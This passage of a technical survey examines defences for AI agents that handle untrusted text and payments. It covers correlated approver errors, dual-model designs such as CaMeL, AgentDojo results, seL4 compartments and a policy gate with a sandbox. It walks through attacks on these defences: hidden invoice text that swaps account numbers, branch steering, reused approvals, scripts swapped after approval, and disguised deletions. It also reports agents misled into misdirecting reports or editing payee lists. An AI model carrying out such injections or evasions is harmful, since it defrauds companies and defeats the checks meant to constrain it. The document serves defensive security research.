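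Pairwise correlation can underestimate how often all members of a larger panel fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), compared with about 2% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The count is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The question format also mattered. At least one model was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. An approver also picks from a short list of answers, but that does not rule out shared errors. Kohli's nine judges had only three options, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

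Shared weaknesses also matter between the proposer and the approver. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model, which had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It accepted 67% of the answers from a Llama model that had scored 51%. An approver built on a model like the proposer's may therefore accept a bad payment because it would have drafted the same one.

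### Accomplices among people

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases and finds that losses rise steeply with the number of people involved.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
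| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that people working together can bypass controls more easily. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it, since larger schemes may need more people. The survey also asked each examiner only for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. It leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that never happened because the would-be thief could not find an accomplice.

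An attacker who exploits a weakness that two AI approvers share needs no accomplice at all.

### Do different models, inputs or checks restore independence?

Buying the second approver from another developer clearly works better than using the same model twice. In one of Chen's comparisons, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In the two-approver example, the lower correlation would reduce the share of bad payments passed from 8.2% to 4.8%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Majority votes among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 27% when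 all three programs came from one model.

Once the models differ, whether they come from the same developer matters much less. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

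Gorbett and colleagues explain why a modest drop in correlation may achieve little. They compared 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to decide whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of each approver matters as much as how different the two are. Suppose two approvers each pass 10% of bad payments, and a company replaces one with an approver from another family that passes 15%. Even if the correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the two together still pass about 4%, as before.

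Rewording the instructions hardly helps. Kohli's judges were worth about 2.2 votes under every wording he tried, and asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Nogueira and colleagues also found that prompt style made almost no difference. In their tests, failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which would help an attacker who can choose the input. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so *p* should fall, but studies by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues found that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

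Giving the approvers different inputs is more promising, but none of these experiments tested it. In each one, all the models or programs received the same material. Different inputs can keep hidden text in an invoice from reaching an approver, even one that runs on the same model as the proposer, but they don't help if both approvers rely on the same poisoned supplier file.

A check that uses no AI also removes the shared model. Ordinary software can compare the account number with an approved list, and the wording of an invoice can't make it ignore a mismatch. But it only protects against what it checks. If 60% of fraudulent invoices carry a false account number, the software stops those and passes the 40% that name an approved supplier but inflate the amount. An attacker who learns about the list will switch to inflated amounts, and stopping the fraud will again depend on the model.

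Software can also catch some shared errors without access to the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite, which a well-made forgery is likely to cause.

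Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. A company can do something similar by testing both approvers on the same set of bad payments and examining every one that passes both. If none of 300 passes, the joint error rate for payments of that kind is probably below 1%. Testing cannot give much stronger assurance, since Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. The test payments should come from people who have tried to fool both approvers at once, because a random sample would miss the weakness that a determined attacker would find.

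## Does keeping the reader of untrusted text away from the tools stop prompt injection?

Keeping the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools stops an attacker from using hidden text to choose an agent's actions, but the attacker can still use it to insert a false value, such as an account number, into an action the user wanted. Since 2023, engineers have designed agents in which one model reads untrusted text, such as a supplier's email, without access to tools, and another calls the tools without seeing that text.

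### Two models and a controller

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider could have written. It has no tools, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between the two.

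When a user requests a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user, so it never receives the text of the email or the summary. Willison allows the quarantined model's answer to go straight to the privileged model only if the controller can check it against a fixed list, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other".

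This division differs from the one between proposer and approver because the privileged model can still make a payment alone. By the measure in *AuthorityLens*, the smallest coalition therefore has one member. The design protects the company because the attacker's text reaches only the model that cannot act.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user can also paste a malicious document into the request, and the privileged model treats the whole request as trusted. Hidden text can still mislead the user through the summary.

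### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another gap. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, although it never read anything malicious.

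Their own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but tracks where every value came from. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. It does this before any model reads the email. An interpreter, again ordinary software, then runs the program. If the user writes "Pay Norwood's invoice for order 1182", the plan might be:

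```
email   = find_email(supplier="Norwood", order=1182)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
order   = look_up_order(1182)
send_payment(account, order.total)
```

Suppose the email contains hidden text claiming that Norwood has changed banks and telling the assistant to forward the company's supplier list to an outside address. The interpreter runs the first line and attaches a label to the email. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the label records a value's sources and permitted readers. Here the source is an outside sender.

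On the second line of the plan, the quarantined model reads the hidden text and follows its instructions. It returns the attacker's account number, which inherits the email's label. It cannot forward the supplier list, because it has no tools and no line of the plan sends that list. The third line fetches the order total, which is labeled as coming from the company's purchase records.

Before running the payment on the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. A policy is a short Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. The account number comes from such a source, so the interpreter refuses the payment. A company could also write the policy so that the interpreter asks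 the user whether to proceed.

A better plan would take the account number from the supplier file. The policy would then allow the payment, the money would go to Norwood, and the hidden text would have no effect. But if the fraudster had poisoned the supplier file in March, the false number would still be labeled as trusted, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. The list of permitted readers helps prevent leaks. If only staff may read the supplier file, a policy can block any email that would send part of it to an outsider, even if a badly written plan calls for one.

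Willison points out that separating the models can also protect privacy. Reading an email is easier than planning, so a company could run a small quarantined model on its own machines to read emails and rent a large model for planning. The large model's provider would never see the emails.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three remaining gaps: trust in the user's first prompt, manipulated output, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a step takes.

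### Results on AgentDojo

Most researchers test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task in a simulated setting and plants an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. It scores whether the agent did the task and whether the attack succeeded. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in an office workspace, a Slack chat, a bank and a travel service.

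Debenedetti and colleagues report in the current version of their paper that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, found that 31.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o mini. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models, switching its policies on and off. They confirmed its security but found a much larger loss in task performance.

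| CaMeL on the banking tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Policies off (GPT-5.2) | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Policies off (MiMo-v2.5) | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| Policies on (GPT-5.2) | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Policies on (MiMo-v2.5) | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

Splitting the models alone stops nearly every attack on these tasks. Adding the policies stops the last few but cuts the number of completed tasks almost in half.

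Garby and colleagues explain why the split is so effective. They found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, a normal plan for the task could not carry out the attack. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, for example, the plan contains no payment, so an injected instruction to send money cannot trigger one. In the other 47, the plan already includes the tool the attacker needs, and only the policies can guarantee protection. An invoice system always falls into this second group because its plans always include a payment.

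Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the split without policies on five models, with AgentDojo's tools distributed among small teams of agents. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the difficulty arises because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool's description.

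Better models lower the risk of prompt injection but do not make the split unnecessary, because the split rules out one kind of attack however good the attacker's wording is. In the same tests, undefended GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the weakness of AgentDojo's attacks more than the strength of the model, since large-scale tests with attackers who adapt have broken every frontier model tried. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) ran a smaller test of ten hard cases with Anthropic's computer-use service. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impostor with a lookalike address instead of to the user's colleague. As Willison argues, a defence that works 99% of the time fails against an attacker who can keep trying until he finds the other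 1%.

### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

A company can get some of CaMeL's protection without adopting all of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argued in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they run on current language models, so they described six patterns for restricted agents that can still do useful work. Four are simpler than the other two, which are the dual-model pattern and writing a plan as code, as CaMeL does.

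| Pattern | How it works | Invoice example | What hidden text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A request for overdue bills starts a standard report | Mislead the person who reads the report |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything, and cannot add to the list afterwards | Read the invoice, then write to the clerk about it | Change the message, but not who receives it |
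| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and software combines the answers | Each invoice gets its own reader, which answers only whether it is overdue | Falsify the answer about its own invoice |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text that the model no longer needs | The model turns a supplier's question into a database search, then writes its reply from the results alone | Influence the search, but not the wording of the reply |

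In plan-then-execute, unlike the dual-model pattern, a single model may do both the planning and the reading. Letting that model read the invoice is safe only because the software refuses any call not on the original list. The model still fills in the details of later calls, so the pattern offers little protection for a payment whose account number comes from the invoice.

Meta's Rule of Two is a rule of thumb for deciding when an agent needs such restrictions. As summarised in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026), an agent should have at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to private data, and being able to change something or send something out. An attacker can steer an agent with all three into leaking or misusing private data.

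The rule is quick to apply but mainly concerns private data. An agent that reads invoices and sends payments, with no access to anything confidential, has only two of the properties and can still pay a fraudster. The rule also covers only one agent at a time, and Alhindi shows that this can hide a problem.

### A kernel that separates the agents

The controller, the interpreter and the fixed list of calls are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Alhindi moves part of that enforcement into seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Machine-checked proofs show that certain configurations of seL4 meet its specification. Alhindi runs each agent and each tool in its own compartment. A program can call another only if it holds an unforgeable permission, known as a capability, which the kernel checks on every call.

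The main example is an accounts-payable team of five agents. One reads supplier emails, one checks invoices against orders, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator assigns the work. The approval agent can reach the bank's "approve" function and the payment agent can reach its "pay" function, but neither can reach the other's, so a payment needs both agents. The kernel also identifies the calling agent to the bank, so a compromised payment agent cannot pose as the approver.

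The team violates the Rule of Two even though each of its five agents satisfies it, because text from an email can travel through the team to agents that see private data and can act. Alhindi tested this with a genuine invoice and a note saying that the supplier had a new bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, and in seven the coordinator changed the supplier's account in the bank's list of payees. Requiring two agents for a payment did not prevent this, since the coordinator could edit the list alone. No money went to the wrong account in those runs, but only because the approvals already named the old account, and the next payment would have gone to whatever account was now on the list.

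Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that contains no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. In 40 runs of the new team, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. This works for invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields, but it would not work for an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

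Alhindi also ran a single agent on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks and gave it only the functions that each task needed. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of tasks, down from 68%. With only 37 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. When a script took over the agent completely and tried every call the attacker needed, the kernel stopped 73% of the attacks.

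These figures measure least privilege, since nobody had to approve the agent's calls. They are a best case, because the permissions came from the benchmark's own solutions, and a company that sets permissions before it knows the task would probably grant more. About half of the attacks that got past the kernel used the payment function, which the task required, to send money to the attacker. The kernel checks who may call a function but not whether the account number is right. Alhindi suggests adding policies like CaMeL's. The prototype ran in an emulator, in a configuration that the proofs do not cover.

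### False values in an approved plan

CaMeL's labels stop a false account number only if the policy can treat its source as untrusted, and sometimes the user has asked the agent to trust that source. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructs, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. This is one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and Debenedetti and colleagues consider it outside what their system should prevent. (The other was a quirk of the scoring, which counted the agent's quotation of some hotel reviews as an attack.) Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built on similar principles, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures were on this same file-payment task.

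An attacker may be able to control which branch of a plan runs without supplying a value. Suppose a plan says "if the goods have arrived, pay the invoice; otherwise ask the clerk". If the quarantined model answers that question from the supplier's email, the supplier can trigger the payment by getting it to answer yes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and tests it on agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Fake cookie notices inside advertisements led the agents to click through to a site the attacker controlled, although every click was part of the approved plan. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen. Versions of the attack got past both checks.

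Foerster and colleagues reply that the attacker can still use only the actions in the plan. One false answer is enough to steer a routine step such as closing a cookie notice, but a transfer of funds may take several that fit together. These limits give a web search some protection, but they help an invoice system less, because the attacker there wants the plan's normal outcome.

Seip and colleagues have a better answer for values that someone can verify elsewhere. In their system, SA-CUA, the privileged model cannot use a value from an untrusted source until it passes a check. A component without access to the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, and ordinary software compares the two. For an invoice, the component would fetch the account number on file, and the software would test whether the invoice's number matches it. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot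 get a number of his choice through it. Asking another model whether the number looks right would be weaker, since the untrusted text can include arguments that persuade that model.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which the attack swaps one value for another of the same type, such as a lookalike email address. With one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, an undefended agent fell for the swap at least once in three attempts on 43.6% of the tasks. SA-CUA never did, and it completed 50.9% of the tasks, compared with 53.4% for the undefended agent. The check depends on a good reference. For some tasks the only reference available was GitHub, where outsiders can also post, and they chose to trust it because the tasks would otherwise have been impossible.

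### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A plan written before the email is read works poorly when the next step depends on what the email says. If a user says "deal with whatever this supplier is asking for", the privileged model cannot determine from that request alone whether to pay a bill, correct an address or cancel an order.

Garby and colleagues saw a planner bypass this separation. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that read the instructions one by one and called the matching tool for each. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it let whoever wrote the file choose from all the tools. The attack succeeded in two runs.

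Computer use makes the problem worse, because an agent normally looks at the screen after every click. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL assumes tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". A click could close a window or approve a loan, depending on where it lands.

Foerster and colleagues argue that such tasks depend less on the screen than they seem to, because a good planner can foresee most of what might appear. Their version of CaMeL writes one long plan with a fallback for each situation. Its plans average 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never runs. They tested it on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without any defence. The protected version completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. They emphasise the second figure, 57%, but reaching it in practice requires somebody to tell which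 of the five attempts worked. The protected version used only 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a similar system that plans one step at a time used almost 30 times as many.

SA-CUA hides the whole screen from the privileged model by default, then uncovers the regions that only the site's operator can change, such as menus and buttons. On 160 screens that Seip and colleagues labelled by hand, it let through no free text from outsiders, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the trustworthy elements.

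| Qwen3.8-27B as the planner | Undefended | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that pose as a necessary step: attack success | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The same tasks: completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary computer tasks, no attack: completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |

SA-CUA recovers most of the lost work when the agent can check what it needs against a trusted source, as in the first set of tasks. The ordinary tasks often require acting on information that nobody can check, and SA-CUA completes only about half as many of them as the undefended agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, it also used 4.2 times as many tokens, even after reusing stored parts of its instructions.

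Some requests cannot be made safe. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding and buying a laptop that meets some condition, when the seller's description is the only evidence of whether it does. For vague requests, they added a classifier that sends the task back to the user before the agent starts. It sends back "Follow the instructions on screen" but accepts "install the package that prints coloured text", which is specific enough to check. An invoice system could similarly refuse "pay whatever has come in" and accept "pay the invoices that match an open order".

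### Who writes the policies?

Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users have to write and update CaMeL's security policies. They also warn that people who face too many approval requests stop reading them. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, said he has trouble thinking through such policies.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this is harder for agents than for phone apps. An app has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets its job from a sentence the user types, and the next sentence may change it. This is a serious objection to using these designs in a general assistant, but a weaker one for paying invoices, where the job is the same every day and a company can write the rules once. Alhindi's accounts-payable team, for example, takes its permissions from a single file that lists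 which tools each agent may use and which other agents it may hand work to.

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so even a correct policy may take effect late. If a plan omits a required approval, the interpreter detects this only when it reaches the payment, by which time the agent may have done an hour's work. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and uses a standard verification tool to look for one that breaks a rule, such as paying before the approver has answered. If it finds one, it sends a description of that path to the privileged model, which writes another plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to close or escalate every ticket before it finishes. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes that a loop could repeat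 any number of times.

The software that applies the policies can also have errors. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter dropped some labels. When a plan inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. To rule out such errors, they wrote Randori in a small language of their own and gave a computer-checked proof that labels always carry over.

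With GPT-5.2, Randori also completed 75% of the banking tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. This is partly because Randori's planner can write exceptions into the plan, declaring in advance that it will trust a particular value from a particular file. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% without exceptions. The planner writes exceptions before it reads anything untrusted, so an attacker cannot ask for one. But the proof does not rule out a planner making too many, and in both successful attacks the planner had made an exception for the file that the attacker had replaced.

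## Does a separate gate between proposal and execution hold?

A gate between proposal and execution stops most dangerous actions, but attackers can reword many actions so that they pass. In the most detailed test so far, an operating-system sandbox caught three-quarters of the attacks that got past the gate.

CaMeL and similar designs restrict what an attacker's text can do to an agent's plan. A policy gate is a component outside the acting model that acts later, allowing, refusing or referring each proposed action regardless of where the plan came from. It can therefore also catch an agent that nobody has attacked, such as one that tries to finish a legitimate task by deleting a protected file or reusing an old approval.

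### Jing's four roles

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, built and tested a gate between proposal and execution in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. The AI agent serves as the planner and drafts actions, a policy gate checks them, an executor carries out the ones that pass, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule. The gate is ordinary software that applies a file of 17 rules, so its decision on an action does not depend on which model proposed it or how persuasively.

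The gate returns one of three verdicts. ALLOW lets the action run immediately. DENY blocks it unless someone explicitly overrides the verdict. ASK holds the action until a person approves it, and the gate blocks it if nobody answers within a fixed time.

The four roles split authority fewer than four ways. *AuthorityLens* does not count software that follows fixed rules as a principal, so by its measure an agent acts alone when its action gets an ALLOW verdict. The gate only limits what the agent can do. Authority is divided when the verdict is ASK, because the action then also needs a person.

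Jing assumes that the attacker fully controls the planner. The attacker can word commands in any way, alter a file after the gate has approved it, and forge or reuse approvals, but cannot change the gate, its rules or the records. The study did not examine collusion between agents, so its results do not cover an attacker who also controls a second agent that answers the approval requests.

### One deletion, from proposal to ledger entry

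Suppose the invoice agent proposes a shell command to delete a duplicate scan of Norwood's invoice. The command could refer to the file by a relative path, a variable, a link from another folder, or the short alias that Windows creates for a long file name. A gate that searches the command for the name of a protected folder will miss some of these.

Jing therefore also lets the agent submit a structured intent, which is a record with fixed fields. For the duplicate scan it might look like this:

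```
operation: delete_file
path:      C:\Invoices\2026\norwood-1182-copy.pdf
script:    cleanup-0417.ps1
```

The request must name an operation from a fixed list and give a complete path, so the gate can approve or reject the request without interpreting shell syntax. The script is the file that will carry out the deletion.

The gate compares the operation and the path with its rules. If the rules protect financial records, the verdict might be ASK, and a clerk approves the deletion. The gate stores the approval with a hash of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. Before running the script, the executor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the stored one. It also checks that the approval is unused, and marks it as used before deleting the file. The ledger records the verdict, the execution, a receipt and a closing entry. If one of these is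 missing, the auditor can report the deletion as unresolved.

Jing added both conditions on the approval after tests failed without them. In an early version, the approval covered the intent but not the script. An agent could get approval to delete the duplicate, replace the script with one that deleted the whole folder, and run that. Jing tried seven versions of this swap, and two deleted a decoy file. Once the system compared the bytes, none of the seven ran.

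A later version still let the agent reuse approvals. That version blocked 77.8% of the replay attempts, and making approvals single-use raised that to 100%. This matters even more for payments, because an agent could use one reusable approval for a $500 invoice to pay it ten times. The executor itself marks each approval as used, because a separate program for that job could fail silently and leave the approval valid.

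Checking a script's bytes does not control what the script reads when it runs. If an approved script takes its file names from a list, an attacker can change the list without changing the script.

### The benchmark

Jing tested the design on 313 cases. They comprise 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to bypass the gate by disguising a dangerous action, 31 attacks on the approval itself, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. Five of the bypass attempts garbled the command so badly that Windows could not have run it, which leaves 117. Jing compared eight variants of the system, of which these five show the main steps:

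| Variant | Bypass attempts that succeeded | Attacks on approvals blocked | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% | – | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Full architecture + byte check | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
| The same + operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

Direct execution let 115 of the 117 bypass attempts through. The simple gate stopped 64 of them, the rest of the architecture stopped 15 more, and the sandbox stopped another 27, which left nine. The byte check made no difference to these attempts because it targets changes made after approval. It raised the number of those changes blocked from 19 to 28 of 31.

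The sandbox caught attacks that the gate had misread, such as paths with reversed slashes, short file aliases, and deletions run through Python instead of the shell. The gate checks requests, while the sandbox limits access to resources, so rewording a command defeats only the gate.

Most of the variants with a gate still accept ordinary shell commands, which give an attacker ways to disguise an action. One variant accepts only structured intents. Four of the 18 attacks that apply to it succeeded, but 18 attacks are too few to show whether refusing shell commands would help much.

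The system did worse on openly dangerous operations than the 7.7% suggests. Jing reports that the simple gate allowed 31.1% of dangerous actions and the complete system 23.0%, which match 23 and 17 of the 74 cases. Some of these are probably ASK verdicts, which request approval. Jing counts them as permission, assuming that an unattended agent may approve its own request. Fewer dangerous actions would go through if an alert person answered the requests.

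All six refusals of ordinary tasks came from the sandbox, not the gate. They happened mainly because the gate's rules allow work in the temporary folder, while the sandbox allows writing only in the current working folder. A company could avoid some of these false refusals by making the gate and the sandbox allow writing in the same folders.

### How far to trust the 7.7%

The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing used a behavioural model (a set of assumptions about what the sandbox would block) instead of running every attack in the finished system. Jing then ran 94 of the bypass attempts against the real sandbox, using a relocated copy of the system. Of these, 66 gave a result that bears on the sandbox, and five of those 66 (7.6%) had an effect.

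The two rates agree only by coincidence. Across the 94 attempts, the behavioural model predicted that five attacks would succeed, but five different ones did. Three of the successful attacks deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox lets the agent write. The fourth result is unclear because of temporary files that the agent had created for itself. The fifth attack did escape the sandbox, which blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. The attack deleted a decoy on another drive without causing an error.

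A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. When Jing ran the same 88 attempts with the sandbox on and off, 45 were refused only with it on, and none were refused only with it off. In an earlier run without the sandbox, two attacks reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file.

That accident affects how to read the whole table. The design assumes that the agent cannot alter the gate, its rules or the ledger, and the sandbox enforces this. If only the sandbox were missing, an attacker might not need to disguise a command, because he could rewrite the rules. The sandbox also came last in the series of variants, so the benchmark does not show how many attacks the sandbox would have stopped without the gate.

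A sandbox cannot replace the gate either. It limits which files and programs an agent can reach, but it cannot separate fraudulent payments from genuine ones sent over the same permitted connection to the bank, so an invoice system would still need the bank's list of approved accounts.

Jing alone designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran the tests, using a single Windows 11 computer. Nine of 117 attempts succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 14.0% for the success rate, accounting only for chance variation. Attackers who study this gate might find disguises outside Jing's 15 families.

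### The auditor and the ledger

The auditor cannot stop an action. It can only find problems that leave a trace in the ledger, and the four defects Jing found in the system show how much it can miss.

| Defect | How it looked from outside |
|---|---|
| A programming error made the gate fail on two kinds of intent | The gate seemed stricter, because it treated the error as a refusal |
| The ledger lost entries when several programs wrote at once | Complete, as long as only one program wrote at a time |
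| An approval did not cover the script's bytes | An approved script ran |
| An agent could reuse an approval | Each use had an ordinary verdict |

Jing found all four by running the benchmark, not by reviewing the design. The refusals and reused approvals looked normal in the ledger, so an auditor would have had little reason to question them. To find the swapped script, Jing had to put a decoy file in its way and check whether the decoy survived.

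The most serious problem for the auditor is that the ledger loses records when more than one program writes to it at once. It recorded every step when the benchmark ran one case at a time, but it lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing at once, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Keeping the ledger out of the agent's reach prevents tampering but not these losses. An attacker could have exploited them by deleting files while other agents were busy.

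Jing fixed the losses by making each program lock the file while it writes, which made writing about 4.5 times slower. The software that reads the ledger also skips damaged lines without a warning, so a separate check has to count them.

Lookups also slow down as entries accumulate. A busy system could collect 50,000 entries within a month or two, and at that size looking up a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut this to under one millisecond. Very old entries are still slow to find, and an attacker could delay the gate by requesting them.

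### Telling the model to ask first

Instructing an agent to seek approval appears to be a poor substitute for a gate. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then had each model judge 150 of the benchmark's cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the bypass attempts.

These figures make the models look worse than they were, because here too a request for approval counts as permission. A model that followed the instruction perfectly, by asking every time, would have scored as a total failure. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its answers and never refused outright, so it was counted as permitting 100% of the dangerous operations. The comparison with the gate is still informative because the gate's ASK verdicts are scored the same way, but the models judged a smaller sample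 of cases.

The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away. Even with the setting that minimises randomness, they gave the same answer all five times on only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. An attacker whose request fails could submit it again. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues more generally against giving such decisions to language models, because they produce "plausible language" and not authoritative rulings.

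OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance for software developers, makes this separation a formal requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The standard lists 191 requirements that an auditor can test, at three levels of strictness. One requires application logic or a policy engine, never the AI model itself, to enforce every access decision. In an earlier draft of the relevant chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the rule also bars a model's output, such as "the user is allowed to do this", from overriding the check. The draft places the rule at Level 2, which OWASP intends for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions.

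The same draft includes most of the requirements Jing arrived at by testing. An approval must apply to the exact parameters of the action, work only once and expire after a set time, and the logs must reveal tampering. *AI-Assisted Secure Coding*, a draft appendix to the standard, applies separation of duties directly by prohibiting agents from approving, merging, signing or deploying what they have generated.

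### Progent and AgentSpec

Even if software enforces the rules, someone has to write them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives much of that work to a language model and then limits what the model can change. Each rule names a tool and restricts its arguments. For example, a rule could allow payments only to Norwood's account and only up to $4,800. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

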